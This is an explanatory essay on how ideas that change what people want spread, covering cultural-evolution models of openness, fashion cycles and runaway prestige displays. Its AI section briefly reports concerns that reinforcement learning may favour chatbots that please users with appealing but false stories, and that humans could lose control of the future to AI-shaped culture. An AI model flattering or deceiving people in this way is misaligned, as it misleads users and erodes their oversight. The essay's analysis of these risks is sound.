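# Ideas that change what their holders want, and how AI alters the selection on them

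## What it means for an idea to change what its holder wants

Some ideas spread partly because they change what people want. For example, a religious creed may teach its members to value winning converts. Someone who takes this teaching to heart comes to want to convert other people, and when she acts on that desire, the creed gains members. Political movements, diets and fan communities can work in much the same way. Cultural evolution, the field that studies this subject, treats changes in what people learn from one another as an evolutionary process. The subject has become more pressing now that software chooses much of what people read and also talks with them.

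The creed is an idea in the broad sense of any belief, value, practice or story that people acquire from others and that exists in competing versions. Researchers also use the terms "cultural variant", "trait" and "meme". Each member is a holder of the idea. A preference is what a holder wants or values, as distinct from what she believes to be true. Her wish to see the neighbours saved is a preference, but her belief in an afterlife is not. Preferences can also pass from person to person, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2009) counts desires and values among cultural traits, alongside skills and beliefs. An idea's cultural fitness is the expected number of new holders it gains through one holder.

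Ideas evolve under the same three conditions as organisms. *A Simple Dual Inheritance Model* (Boyd and Richerson, 1976) takes these conditions from Darwin: a trait must vary, it must pass from one carrier to the next, and some versions must become more numerous than others because of their characteristics. Suppose a creed exists in two versions, identical except that one praises recruiting. Before dying or leaving, each member of the recruiting version recruits 1.2 new members on average, and each member of the other version recruits one. If both versions start with 100 members, then after ten such generations the recruiting version will have about 619 and the other will still have 100, even if nobody plans it.

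Writers on the subject often say that such an idea "favours itself" or is "selfish". The phrase means that the idea gets more copies, and nothing else. The anthropologist F. T. Cloak (1976), in *The Evolutionary Success of Altruism and Urban Social Order*, gives it an exact sense: a behaviour benefits the "instruction" behind it if the instruction later occurs in more places than it would have done without the behaviour. Dawkins (1976), in *Memes*, the chapter of *The Selfish Gene* that introduced the word "meme", likewise warns that purpose is only a metaphor here. His later notes to the chapter contain a good illustration. Most people sing "For the sake of auld lang syne", although Burns wrote "For auld lang syne". Dawkins's explanation is that the hard consonants of "sake" carry across a noisy room, so that a child who does not know the words picks up the wrong ones. The singers have no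 liking for the error, and the error has no designs on the singers. (Whether an idea could have purposes in some stronger sense is a question best put to a historical case, such as the European witch trials.)

The song also shows why we should distinguish three claims: that an idea spreads, that it changes what people want, and that it spreads because of that change. The misremembered line spread without changing anyone's wants. An ideal of solitude may profoundly change a hermit's wants but win him hardly any followers, because he lives alone. All three claims plausibly hold for food preferences in rats. Boyd and Richerson (1996) report that young rats acquire a taste for a food when they smell it on the fur of other rats. A rat with the new taste presumably eats more of that food and so carries the smell to the next rat.

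### Four routes

A changed preference can help an idea in at least four ways. First, the holder may come to want to keep the idea and avoid its rivals. A child who grows up supporting one football club believes it is a good club, but she would also hate to support another, and she stops listening when friends praise theirs. Dawkins sees a similar pattern in the story of Doubting Thomas, which encourages listeners to admire the apostles who needed no evidence. A believer who has learned to admire such faith has a motive not to look for evidence that might end it.

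The holder may also come to want to pass the idea on. New runners, for example, pester their colleagues to join them on Saturday. Dawkins gives the more elaborate example of priestly celibacy. If marriage takes up time that a priest would otherwise spend on his flock, a norm of celibacy can spread through the priesthood by teaching, even though a gene for celibacy would die out. Boyd and Richerson used the same example in 1976 and described it as a possible shift of resources from genetic offspring to cultural "offspring".

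Less obviously, an idea can change what its holders want by changing whom they admire. A teenager who takes up skateboarding begins to look up to the best skaters, and then copies their shoes, slang and opinions. People tend to imitate those they admire, so when an idea teaches its holders to admire whoever displays it most, those displays gain more imitators. The process can reinforce itself. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives enormous mansions as an example of the runaway displays that Boyd and Richerson's theory predicts, and compares them to the peacock's tail. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Hail Richerson & Boyd*, the same two researchers apply this reasoning to family size, arguing that values that bring prestige and economic success can spread by imitation even when the people who hold them have fewer children.

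Finally, the holder may give resources to whatever channel spreads the idea. A listener who comes to care about a podcast's cause may pay for a subscription, which funds more episodes and reaches more listeners without her having to persuade anybody herself. In *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, Jan Kulveit mentions the large crosses on Alpine summits. Human biology alone does not explain why people wanted them there enough to haul them up. As AI spreads, Kulveit thinks the most likely danger is ideas that convince people to spend resources on having AI systems spread them.

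All four routes depend on a difference between culture and genes. A child receives her genes all at once but acquires ideas over many years. Boyd and Richerson pointed out in 1976 that messages received early can therefore affect which later ones she accepts. An idea that changes her preferences early in life can affect whether she adopts the ideas that later compete with it. Some formal models build on this by treating the willingness to copy others as something that people also learn.

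### Appealing, informing and changing

Many ideas spread by appealing to wants that people already have, and from outside they can look just like ideas that create new wants. Dawkins's discussion of religion contains examples of both, along with an intermediate case, though he does not sort them this way. The idea that a god will put right the injustices of this world appeals to the believer's existing wish for justice and comfort. The threat of hell fire is the intermediate case, because it changes a belief but not a want. People already want to avoid burning, and they behave differently once they believe that disobedience leads to it. Of these examples, only the praise of faith as a virtue alters a preference, because it changes what the believer values.

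A rough test is to imagine correcting the belief. A man who fasts only because he fears hell will stop once someone convinces him that hell does not exist, but a man who has come to love fasting will continue. The test is hard to run in practice because a click, a donation or a day of fasting looks the same whatever the motive. The motive can also change, since a man who fasts out of fear for years may grow fond of it.

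Cloak's essay describes both an idea that exploits existing pleasures and one that reshapes them. He asks how a bad habit could persist if it leaves its carriers with fewer children. A neighbour without the habit does have more children, he explains, but some of those children pick it up by watching and keep it because it is pleasant. The habit exploits a capacity for pleasure that evolved because it was useful for other things. In his account of food sharing, the pleasures themselves change. At first one person hands over food only because another bites him when he refuses. Training or long selection can then replace the biting, until the sharer's descendants get "nothing but the greatest pleasure" from giving food away. Cloak also allows for a version inside a single nervous system, where a person feels bad just for wanting to keep the food.

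Tobacco, which Cloak also discusses, falls on both sides of the distinction. Smoking works on a capacity for pleasure the smoker already had, but it also leaves him with a craving he did not have before. In such cases, it seems better to treat the distinction as one of degree than to choose one side.

### Whether the holder loses by it

A preference-changing idea need not harm anyone. The runner who now loves running is probably healthier for it. The scientific habit of asking for evidence is as much a preference-changing idea as blind faith is. People who acquire it come to want evidence, grow impatient with claims that lack it, admire those who supply it and vote to fund laboratories. Cloak distinguishes what benefits an instruction from what benefits the person who carries it. He thinks that by far the most common kind of successful instruction benefits its carrier and also feels pleasant.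 His examples of the opposite extreme, the "complete parasite", are smoking, heroin and believing advertisements. In his 1989 notes, Dawkins welcomes a similar proposal by the brain scientist Juan Delius, who placed memes on a spectrum from malignant parasites to benign symbionts.

Mathematical models can address how much harm an idea can do and still spread, which depends on how it travels. Deciding what counts as harm is a separate problem, because the idea may have changed the standard by which its holder judges. A celibate priest does as badly as possible if the measure is number of descendants, but he may have lived well by his own present values. Before ordination he might have wanted a family, but it is not clear that his earlier wishes should decide the matter, since the same rule would condemn most education. His present wishes are not a reliable guide either, because a sufficiently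 thorough conversion would always pass that test. A workable compromise is to call an idea parasitic only if it spreads while leaving its holders worse off by some standard that does not come from the idea itself, such as their health, safety or solvency.

Kulveit predicts that if people gradually lose control of the future to AI, it "will probably feel fine", because the culture of the time will explain why the loss is right. One reader replied to his post that people already use their resources badly by their own standards, and that being talked out of their wealth by an AI-made culture would be more of the same. This is a fair point about waste, but it doesn't cover the people Kulveit has in mind, because their standards have changed.

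### Where the thought comes from

By 1975 Cloak had proposed that culture consists of instructions stored in the nervous system. A year later, in *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins named him among those already exploring the same direction, and added a blunt statement of the principle, that a cultural trait may have evolved as it has "simply because it is advantageous to itself". As Luke McCrohon notes, the book left it unclear whether a meme was in the head or out in the world, and when Dawkins settled on knowledge in the brain in 1982, he came close to Cloak's view. The mathematics came mostly from others. Boyd and Richerson's *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) has chapters on conflicts between cultural and genetic evolution and on the runaway process behind prestige displays.

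The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007, revised 2023) reports that memetics never became well established, and gives several reasons. People seldom copy an idea exactly. Someone who enjoys a friend's sponge cake and then bakes one may be using a recipe she already knew. And most ideas, unlike copies of a gene, don't come from a single source. A child may pick up belief in God from a whole village. These are serious problems for a theory that requires faithful copying, but the argument about preferences requires only that later holders resemble earlier ones and that some versions of an idea gain more holders than others.

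Flinn and Alexander (1982), in *Culture Theory*, objected that Cloak, Dawkins and others had separated culture from biology, even though natural selection had shaped how people learn and whom they trust. If so, one might expect people to resist ideas that work against them. Boyd and Richerson's 1976 model suggests that this protection is limited. The capacity for culture must benefit the genes on average, or genes for it would not have lasted, but particular cultural traits can still fall short of what would be best for the genes.

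The other objection, from the Stanford entry, is that taking the meme's point of view does not show that anyone is being manipulated. A theory's success can be described as the victory of a selfish meme or as the result of scientists choosing the theory because it explained more, and both descriptions fit the same events. This seems right, and it means that an idea's spread alone does not show that the idea took people over. The objection leaves open where the scientists got their taste for explanation, which they largely learned from other scientists.

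### Where AI enters

The three conditions for evolution don't require holders to be human, so an AI system can be a holder too. *Cognition spaces* (2026) notes that for most of the past, ideas could persist only in human minds and institutions, whereas language models now copy and recombine them easily and pass them back to people. Kulveit gives the example of Google's AI, which in May 2024 recommended adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off, a tip that came from an eleven-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist tried it and wrote an article about it, the article entered training data, and AI systems were soon citing it to recommend adding an eighth of a cup. As far as anyone knows, the recipe spread without making anyone want to eat glue.

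*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of AI's part in the process, tracing how intelligent machines affect variation, transmission and selection. In practice, AI enters the process by producing content, selecting what people see, and taking part in conversation.

The best evidence on how AI produces new variants of ideas comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, in part with a move that it gave a one in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. The quality of professional play had barely risen since 1950, but it jumped after the match. Players copied some of the program's moves and developed others unlike the program's or earlier players' moves. New Go moves hardly change what a player wants, so the case shows only that variants made by machines can enter human culture and that people then build on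 them. But a larger supply of variants gives selection more to act on, and some of those variants may change preferences.

Recommendation feeds, which are streams of content ranked by software that predicts how users will react, select which ideas a user meets and need not create any themselves. A feed may show her what people with similar histories liked, and it can also suggest whom to follow. Brinkmann and colleagues note that companies often tune these systems for engagement, which favours emotionally and morally charged material. Users who see a lot of outrage may conclude that others value it, and creators learn to make what the ranking will distribute. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) states that such algorithms shape preferences as well as respond to them. That may well be true, but Brinkmann and colleagues list measuring it as an open problem, because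 the effects of ranking are hard to separate from ordinary social learning and from users' own choices.

*Machine culture* argues that recommenders have mostly shaped preferences implicitly, through the position of items on a page, whereas language models may increasingly persuade people explicitly. A chatbot can answer an objection or teach a beginner, much as a human recruiter or teacher does. People also influence chatbots. Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, for instance with human raters. Brinkmann and colleagues warn that this may favour systems that please the people they talk to, including by telling them appealing but false stories.

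*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further than the earlier paper. It argues that the printing press and recommendation algorithms amplified human culture without replacing the humans in it, but that AI could in principle replace them entirely. Under its definition of "memetic capture", people can no longer recognise what has happened, so researchers could not test for this just by asking them. They would need some record of what those people had wanted beforehand.

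## Models in which ideas change how willing people are to copy

People learn from others whether to learn from others. Parents teach their children to listen to schoolteachers, and groups of teenagers may discourage their members from listening to adults. Both examples come from a textbook chapter, *Social learning of social learning rules*. If willingness to copy passes from person to person, selection can act on it as on any other idea.

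*Cultural evolution developing its own rules* (Ghirlanda, Enquist and Nakamaru, 2006) uses a simple mathematical model to study selection on two learned characteristics. A person's openness is how likely she is to copy others, and her persuasiveness is how likely others are to copy her. When she copies somebody, she takes on that person's openness and persuasiveness. The population quickly fills with people who influence others and are hard to influence themselves, even though genes play no part in the model. The researchers call this resistance to influence "conservatism", meaning a reluctance to adopt anything new, whatever its politics.

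### Why a closed mind pays

Ghirlanda, Acerbi and colleagues later gave a formula that explains this result, in *The Sometimes Evitable Route to Conservatism and Persuasiveness* (2010). They call a combination of openness and persuasiveness a cultural type. Suppose a woman holds a type with openness p and persuasiveness q, in a population where the averages are P and Q. When she meets someone, she swaps her type for theirs only if she is open enough and they are persuasive enough, and the chance of that is p × Q. On average she keeps her type for 1/(pQ) meetings, so if the chance is one in four, she keeps it for four meetings.

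Meanwhile, each person who meets her copies her with probability Pq. Multiplying this probability by the number of meetings gives the expected number of new holders, Pq/(pQ), which is the cultural fitness of her type. The table gives this fitness for a population in which P and Q are both 0.5.

| Her openness (p) | Her persuasiveness (q) | Meetings before she changes | Chance that each observer copies her | New holders |
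|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 4 | 0.375 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 40 | 0.25 | 10 |

An average type only replaces itself. Halving its openness from 0.5 to 0.25 doubles its fitness, while raising its persuasiveness by 0.25 increases fitness by only half. Persuasiveness also has a limit, because even a holder with the maximum score of 1 still has to find people who are open, and so gains at most two new holders. Lowering openness has no such limit in the formula, because each halving doubles the time a holder spends showing the same type to everyone she meets.

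For very small changes from the starting point, lowering openness and raising persuasiveness increase a type's fitness about equally. The advantage of lowering openness grows as average openness falls. Once the average reaches 0.1, a type that lowers openness by another 0.05 doubles its fitness, but a type that raises persuasiveness from 0.5 to 0.55 increases its fitness by only a tenth.

The textbook chapter illustrates the point with a room of people who keep copying the colours of each other's T-shirts. One person always wears red. If nothing else affects what people wear, everyone will end up in red. The chapter also simulates 1,000 people who differ only in openness, leaving persuasiveness out. Each person meets somebody at random and copies that person's openness with a probability equal to her own openness. This copying soon drives average openness almost to zero, so people almost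 stop copying each other.

These models describe one of the four ways a changed preference can help an idea, which is by leading its holder to avoid rival ideas. But they reduce this avoidance to a single number, p, so the same low p could describe someone who despises new ideas or someone who seldom hears any. The models imply that selection would favour closed minds if people copied their openness from one another. Finding out whether an actual creed or diet lowers its holders' openness requires observation.

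### An objection about persuasiveness

Julian Xue and Andre Costopoulos challenged the model in *The Evitable Route to Zealotry* (2010). They first made it more realistic by letting people make mistakes when copying, limiting how much people could change at a time, and giving the population a spatial structure. Openness and persuasiveness still ended up within about 0.1 of the original values. Then they gave each person another cultural "attribute", whose spread depended on how open and persuasive people were. When people changed only slightly in each interaction, persuasiveness no longer rose to high values, and several versions of the attribute could coexist.

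Ghirlanda and colleagues reran both models with 100 people and 5,000 time steps, and conceded the point about persuasiveness after finding that even their own model does not always make people persuasive. This follows from the formula, because openness falls so fast that people soon hardly copy each other, which gives selection little chance to raise persuasiveness. They kept the result on closed minds. In the manuscript of the reply, *Reply to Xue & Costopoulos*, they add that total conservatism fails to appear in the simulations only because no totally closed person ever appears to start it.

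Variety survives in Xue and Costopoulos's model because of an unusual assumption that people's openness and persuasiveness are reset to random values whenever they adopt a different attribute. Ghirlanda and colleagues removed these resets one at a time and found that the variety depended on the openness reset. People who adopt something new tend to be unusually open, so a random new value usually makes them less open. The population ends up even more closed than in the original model, and different attributes persist because almost nobody changes any more.

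Ghirlanda and colleagues thought such a sudden change in personality might describe religious conversion better than it describes acquiring a new taste in food or clothes. If they are right, converts should become harder to convert a second time, whereas someone who has just started eating sushi should be as willing as before to try something else. This would be worth testing, since the two kinds of change would then affect what people learn next quite differently.

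### Learning enough to be worth copying

Real people do not refuse everything new, as the researchers had admitted from the start. In *Cultural evolution and individual development of openness and conservatism*, Acerbi, Enquist and Ghirlanda (2009) looked for something within culture that could keep people open to new ideas. They suggested that a person has to learn a good deal before anyone will want to copy her. A chess player who decides at ten that she has nothing left to learn may hold that opinion for life, but she will never play well enough for others to adopt it from her.

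They started with a simple case, in which this protection fails. People are either open or closed, and either effective or ineffective at passing on their traits. Everyone starts open and ineffective. Whenever an open person meets an effective one, the open person has a 50% chance of adopting one of the other's two traits, picked at random. People have an average of 100 meetings in a lifetime. Once the population settles, 46% of people are closed and effective, and only 4% are open and effective. The other half cannot pass anything on. Some of them are newcomers, and the rest became closed before they became effective.

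Open and effective people are rare because they do not stay open for long. In 46% of her meetings, such a person faces someone closed and effective. She adopts a trait in half of those meetings, and half the time it is the closed trait, so she has about an 11.5% chance of becoming closed at each meeting. On average she stays open for about eight meetings. A closed person stays closed until she dies, which gives her roughly 12 times as long to influence newcomers.

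The second model gives people more to learn. Each person has M features, such as a way of dressing or of playing music, and a preference for each feature when she sees it in others. The chance that an observer o copies a demonstrator m, meaning the person she is watching, is:

P_om = (1/M) Σ p_oi q_mi

Here p_oi is the observer's preference for feature i, q_mi is how strongly the demonstrator shows that feature, and the sum runs over all M features. Suppose the only two features are music and clothes. A fan has a preference of 0.9 for a pop star's kind of music and 0.1 for the star's kind of clothes, and the star shows both at strength 1. The chance that the fan copies the star is (0.9 + 0.1)/2, or 0.5. If the fan does copy, each of the star's features and preferences has some chance of passing to the fan, who may adopt the clothes despite having cared little for them, along with the star's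 own likes and dislikes.

A person's preferences thus determine how open she is to copying others, since someone with weak preferences for everything hardly copies anybody. To spread her traits widely, she needs strong features, so that people copy her, and weak preferences, so that she stays the same while they do. But she can acquire strong features only by copying others, which requires strong preferences. The most successful demonstrators first learn a lot from others and then stop copying.

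How open the population remains depends on how long learning takes. In simulations of 100 people with ten features each, openness collapsed when each item had a 50% chance of being passed on in a successful interaction, because newcomers picked up their elders' features and closed-mindedness in the same few meetings. At 25%, openness survived because learners needed many meetings to become worth copying. Those who stayed open longest became the best demonstrators, and they passed on their openness along with everything else. At 5%, people were willing to copy but rarely did, because they had almost nothing to show each other. With 50 features instead of ten, openness survived even when transmission was very efficient.

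The textbook chapter rebuilds this model in a slightly different form and gets the same pattern. Average openness settles at about 0.12 with ten traits to learn and at about 0.4 with 50. Longer lives and faster learning both make the population more closed, because they give people time to finish learning and then spend years influencing others.

Some of what psychologists know about ageing fits the model. Older people tend to score lower on openness to experience in personality tests, and personality changes more between 30 and 50 than between 50 and 70. Acerbi and colleagues point out that working memory and speed of reasoning decline at a steady rate, so declining faculties alone would not explain why personality change slows. But many things change between 30 and 70, and the fit doesn't show that people learned their conservatism from others. The model's more distinctive prediction is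 that openness depends on how much there is to learn. Acerbi and colleagues knew of no direct data on this, and offered only the observation that traditional societies tend to be small and evidence that small groups maintain smaller cultural repertoires.

### Preferences that fade as fashions spread

When people copy preferences as well as the things preferred, a preference can disappear just as the thing becomes popular. *The Logic of Fashion Cycles* (Acerbi, Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2012) proposed this as an explanation of fads. For example, people can start wearing a new style of hat and start liking it separately, and they can lose either trait by copying someone who lacks it. Someone who likes the hat is more likely to copy a person wearing it. A wearer who does not like it is more likely to give it up after meeting someone bareheaded.

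In one run of the model, 75% of people started with the preference (liking the hat) and only 5% with the trait (wearing it). The many who like the hat soon copy the few who wear it, so the hat spreads. By then most wearers also like the hat, and this starts to make the liking less common. A wearer who likes the hat is still inclined to copy other wearers, including indifferent ones, and may pick up their indifference. An indifferent wearer is less inclined to copy her. The liking fades, and after a while people stop wearing the hat too.

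This follows from one equation. The share of people who like the hat, g, falls at a rate of (w − u) × g × x_T, where x_T is the share who wear the hat without liking it and w − u is the amount by which liking the hat raises the chance of copying. Nothing in the equation can make g rise, and the more strongly a preference inclines people to copy, the faster it disappears. Starting with many hat wearers, for instance through a promotional sale, doesn't make the hat last, because it will go out of use unless enough people like it.

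A second version of the model, with many traits at once, covers where the liking first comes from. A preference spreads if influential people happen to have it. On a scale from −1 to 1, the most influential tenth of the population had an average early preference of 0.08 for traits that later caught on, only slightly higher than the 0.02 for traits that did not. Across the simulated traits, preferences changed before popularity did, by about a fifth of the trait's lifetime.

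Acerbi and colleagues compared this version with two other models, using records of American first names and of dogs registered with the American Kennel Club between 1926 and 2005. Names that rose quickly also tended to fall quickly, with a correlation of 0.82, and for dog breeds the correlation was 0.53. The preference model produced a correlation of 0.50. A "neutral" model, in which people copy each other at random, produced none. A model in which high-status people drop whatever becomes common among everyone else produced 0.58, but it could not produce lasting favourites such as the names Mary and John, because high-status people in that model abandon anything that becomes popular.

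The preference model did best overall, but the evidence for it is indirect because the records show how many parents chose a name, not how many liked it. The researchers also accept that a more elaborate status model might fit better than the one they tried. A stronger test would be to ask people every few years what they think of a name and check whether they come to like it less while it is still common.

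### Preferences and markers that run away together

In Boyd and Richerson's theory of indirect bias, from *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, people also copy both displays and preferences, but the preference need not fade. Indirect bias means that learners prefer to copy certain people, regardless of the merits of what they copy. The online tutorial *Model 4* gives successful people and old people as examples. Learners need some visible marker of whom to copy, such as a large house, and they may have learned how much to care about that marker.

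A calculation much cruder than the published models shows how the marker and the admiration for it can grow together. Suppose half the population admires large houses, the other half is indifferent, and half of each group owns one. In the first round, people copy only houses. Admirers copy owners of large houses, and everybody else copies at random. Now all the admirers have large houses but only half the indifferent people do, so two thirds of the owners of large houses are admirers. In the second round, people copy both the house and the attitude. The admirers again copy owners of large houses, and two thirds of them end up as admirers. The others copy at random, and half of them end up as admirers. The share of admirers has risen from 50% to about 58%, even though nobody chose whom to copy based on their views on houses. If admirers always prefer the larger of two houses, the process can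 continue with ever larger houses.

R. A. Fisher first proposed the idea in biology, to explain exaggerated sexual ornaments. Lande and Arnold (1985) describe how female mating preferences, once established, can become strong enough to override natural selection for the kind of male that survives best. The genetic models they discuss can produce runaway exaggeration, but they can also have a line of equilibria, each pairing a male trait with a strength of preference, and a population may drift along this line by chance. Boyd and Richerson's chapter describes a cultural counterpart to this drift, which they call the drift-away process. It may lead two similar societies to admire different things for no particular reason, whereas a runaway process makes a display keep growing.

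Fashion cycles and runaway differ in how the preference affects copying. In the fashion model, liking a hat makes a person copy more often, so she is more likely to change and her liking is less likely to last. Under indirect bias, admiring large houses affects whom a person copies but need not make her copy more often, so she can remain as steady an example to others as anyone else.

The two theories therefore differ in what happens to the preference when a display is near its peak. If large houses are a fashion, admiration for them should already be falling while they are still common, and a quick rise should lead to a quick fall. If they are a runaway marker, admiration should still be growing along with the houses, and should be strongest among people who own the largest. Only something outside the process, such as the cost of building, would stop the growth. A count of large houses could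 look the same in both cases for decades, so a test needs a record of what people admired as well as what they built.

### Displays that create goals

A later model from the same group as the 2006 paper returns to the people who pass ideas on. In *Cultural traits operating in senders are driving forces of cultural evolution*, Enquist, Jansson and colleagues (2024) distinguish traits that work in the sender, such as speaking well, from traits that work in the receiver, such as trusting strangers. Speaking well can help its own spread, because the speaker already has the trait when someone copies it. Trusting strangers cannot help a person acquire that trait, because she doesn't have it yet. Once she does, it can only make her more likely to lose it by copying the next person she meets.

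People copy each other at an ordinary rate p₀ and die at a rate β, and newcomers without any traits replace those who die. A sender trait lasts if it raises the rate of copying above p₀ + β. A receiver trait lasts on its own only if it lowers the rate below p₀ − β. With p₀ at 0.05 and β at 0.02, a sender trait such as a way of speaking would have to raise the rate above 0.07, and a receiver trait such as an attitude to strangers would have to lower it below 0.03. This agrees with the earlier result that selection on receivers favours closed minds.

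Enquist and colleagues nevertheless conclude that sender traits are probably the stronger force, which seems to reverse the 2010 result. Much of the difference comes from the limits built into each model. In the 2010 formula nobody dies, so a holder with a closed mind can keep influencing people indefinitely, while persuasiveness cannot exceed 1. In the 2024 model a holder with a closed mind can keep an idea only until death, while the rate at which a good sender passes ideas on has no fixed maximum. The 2024 assumption about death is clearly more realistic. It is harder to say how much better than average a persuader can be, and the answer probably differs a great deal between a kitchen conversation and a television broadcast.

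The 2024 paper also contains the most direct model of a preference-changing idea in this literature. Someone sees a trendy jacket and comes to want one. Nobody can see that wish, so it can't spread by itself. But when she saves up and buys the jacket, other people see her wearing it and want one too. The display (wearing the jacket) spreads the goal (wanting one), which leads to more displays. In one simulation, about 55% of people ended up with both the goal and the display, and another 15% had only the goal. The harder the display is to obtain, the more people want it without having it.

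### What people have learned as a filter

Most of these models combine a person's preferences into a single chance of copying. In *The dynamics of cultural systems*, Jansson (2026) describes a more selective process in which people's existing beliefs filter new ones. Someone who believes in many gods may readily accept one more to explain thunder, but someone who believes in one god will not. Each belief a person accepts also becomes part of the filter, so later ideas have to fit with more existing beliefs.

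Jansson distinguishes judging an idea by its content from judging it by its source. Most people can't check a report from a distant war, so they judge it by whether the person telling them seems to share their values and assumptions. People also filter what they pass on. Someone may talk happily about last month's avant-garde jazz concert but not mention her love of ABBA.

Acquired goals have especially lasting effects. Hunger explains why people look for food, but not why somebody would spend hours on a soufflé. Once a person has learned to want to be a pianist or an influencer, she spends years looking for whatever seems to advance that goal. Other acquired ideas change the standards people use to judge claims. Training in critical thinking makes people more demanding about whether claims fit together, while the teaching that God works in mysterious ways makes them less demanding. Jansson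 notes that this teaching can support a set of beliefs that would otherwise look inconsistent.

When a whole group shares such standards, they become norms about whom to believe and what kinds of argument count. Schools, courts and scientific journals then turn some of these norms into rules. A student may never decide for herself that peer review is a good test of a claim, but whoever chose her reading list will already have applied it. Jansson argues that recommendation feeds now automate part of this filtering, because recommending what similar users liked amounts to choosing for each user whom to trust.

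Selective filters might let an idea avoid the trade-off in the 2009 model. A creed that closed its members' minds to everything would leave them with little to teach, but one that closed their minds only to rival creeds and made them eager to study its own scriptures could keep its members and still make them good teachers. This is a plausible extension of the models, not a result from them, because a single overall chance of copying cannot represent someone who readily copies some ideas and refuses others.

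Some evidence supports the existence of these filters. Jansson reports research on moral opinion in the United States which found that arguments from care and fairness can persuade both liberals and conservatives, while arguments from authority, loyalty or purity persuade only conservatives. Positions with stronger support from care and fairness arguments have also gained more support over time. These findings are consistent with the claim that people's values affect which new ideas they accept, but they do not show that the values became common because of this effect.

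### How much depends on tastes that stay put

In all the models so far, social learning can reshape preferences. In *Weak content preferences stabilize culture*, Acerbi and de Courson instead assume "content preferences" that favour one particular option, stay fixed throughout each run of the model, and do not depend on what other people do. A child's preference for pizza over boiled spinach is roughly of this kind. Acerbi and de Courson ask whether such a preference, if weak, can still affect what people choose when social influence is strong.

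Even when people mostly copy others, a weak preference can usually decide which option spreads. Suppose there are two options, A and B, and at each step every person has a small chance, α, of switching to A because she likes it. Otherwise she copies someone, and she is more likely to copy people with prestige. However small α is, everyone ends up with A, and prestige speeds this up. Prestigious people are no more likely than others to hold A, so copying them makes the swings in A's popularity larger without favoring either option, and the weak preference determines where those swings end.

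The exception is the conformity version, in which each person looks at three others and adopts whichever option most of them have. If B starts with a large majority, a weak preference for A may not be enough to overcome it. When α is 0.1, for example, the equations imply that A settles at about 14% of the population if it starts below roughly 36%. Once α passes one eighth, A takes over completely, however large B's initial majority.

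These results limit how much copied preferences can explain. If most people have even a slight but lasting dislike of fasting, for example, a fashion for fasting has to work against it constantly. But this limit depends on the model's two main assumptions, that social influence doesn't consistently favour one option and that preferences are stable. Acerbi and de Courson note that in earlier models, where social influence always favoured the same option, it could decide the outcome or help decide it. A preacher who recommends fasting every week also consistently favours one option. And an idea of the kind discussed here would change the preferences that the model defines as stable.

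Their threshold suggests that such a change might look sudden to anyone who tracked only the number of holders, even if the preference behind it had been growing slowly. Suppose an idea gradually makes people fonder of it, so that α rises from 0.1 to 0.125. In a conformist population where the idea began as a minority view, its share would rise only from about 14% to 25%. With the next small increase in α, it would spread to everyone.

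## Models of how much an idea can harm its holders and still spread

The models of openness and fashion leave out the damage an idea does to the people who hold it. Damage matters because a movement that sends its members out recruiting every evening will probably win more converts per week than one that meets for an hour on Sundays, but its members will burn out sooner. Biologists study the same trade-off in disease. A pathogen that multiplies quickly passes more easily to other people but also makes its host sicker. *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?* explains that a strain that keeps its host in bed will lose out to a milder one whose host walks around infecting people.

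Disease models calculate how many people a host infects by multiplying the number of new infections per day by the number of days the host stays infectious. The same calculation can be applied to an invented creed. Suppose harm from the creed removes its holders, through exhaustion, bankruptcy or death, at a rate a, measured in units where the ordinary drop-out rate is 1. A holder then stays for an average time of 1/(1 + a). Suppose also that she wins converts at a rate of √a, so that greater demands bring more converts, but with diminishing returns because she starts to run out of friends. In total, she wins an average of √a/(1 + a) converts.

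This total peaks at 0.5 when a is 1 and falls to 0.4 when a is 0.25 or 4. The most successful version of the creed therefore halves the time its holders would otherwise have stayed. The total is lower for milder versions because they recruit more slowly, and for harsher versions because they lose their recruiters sooner.

The result depends on the diminishing returns. If converts rose in direct proportion to a, the total would be a/(1 + a), which keeps growing however harsh the creed becomes. Visher, Evensen and colleagues (2021), in *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence*, report that the same holds for disease, and *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer* adds that maximum harm is also best if the gains accelerate. Direct evidence on the shape of this curve is limited even for disease, and for creeds and diets the curve is a guess. Cressler,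 McLeod and colleagues (2015), in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, found surprisingly few demonstrations of the trade-off in disease, partly because experiments seldom measured the rates the models use. Visher and colleagues do list several studies, including work on HIV and malaria, in which the pathogen does best at an intermediate level of harm.

The trade-off also limits only the kinds of harm that stop a holder from passing the idea on. Cressler and colleagues note that most disease models count deaths and ignore infertility, because a host's loss of offspring usually doesn't reduce the parasite's spread. Similarly, a creed that costs its members their savings may spread just as well if they keep recruiting. Some parasites spread only after killing their host, and a martyr's death may likewise win more converts than his preaching did.

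People can also leave an idea without coming to any harm. In *A model for the evolutionary diversification of religions*, Doebeli and Ispolatov (2008) treat religions as infections that people can catch and lose. They assume that people lose their faith faster once a religious society has grown large enough to oppress its lower classes. In their model, a religion that harms its followers can therefore lose them through disillusionment as well as through death.

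### From parents or from strangers

If a creed spreads only from parents to children, harming the parents gains it no extra holders. Suppose a holder raises children in the creed at a steady rate of 1 for as long as she stays. She then raises 1/(1 + a) of them, which is greatest when the creed does no harm (a = 0). If she also recruits strangers as before, the total is (1 + √a)/(1 + a), which is greatest when a is about 0.17, far below the best value of 1 for a creed that only recruits strangers.

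Biologists have good evidence for this pattern. In a comparison of worms that live on fig wasps, described by Cressler and colleagues, those that spread more often between unrelated wasps did more damage. When experimenters made parasites spread more from parent to offspring and less between unrelated hosts, the parasites became milder. Keeping hosts from moving around had a similar effect, because an aggressive strain soon runs out of neighbours to infect.

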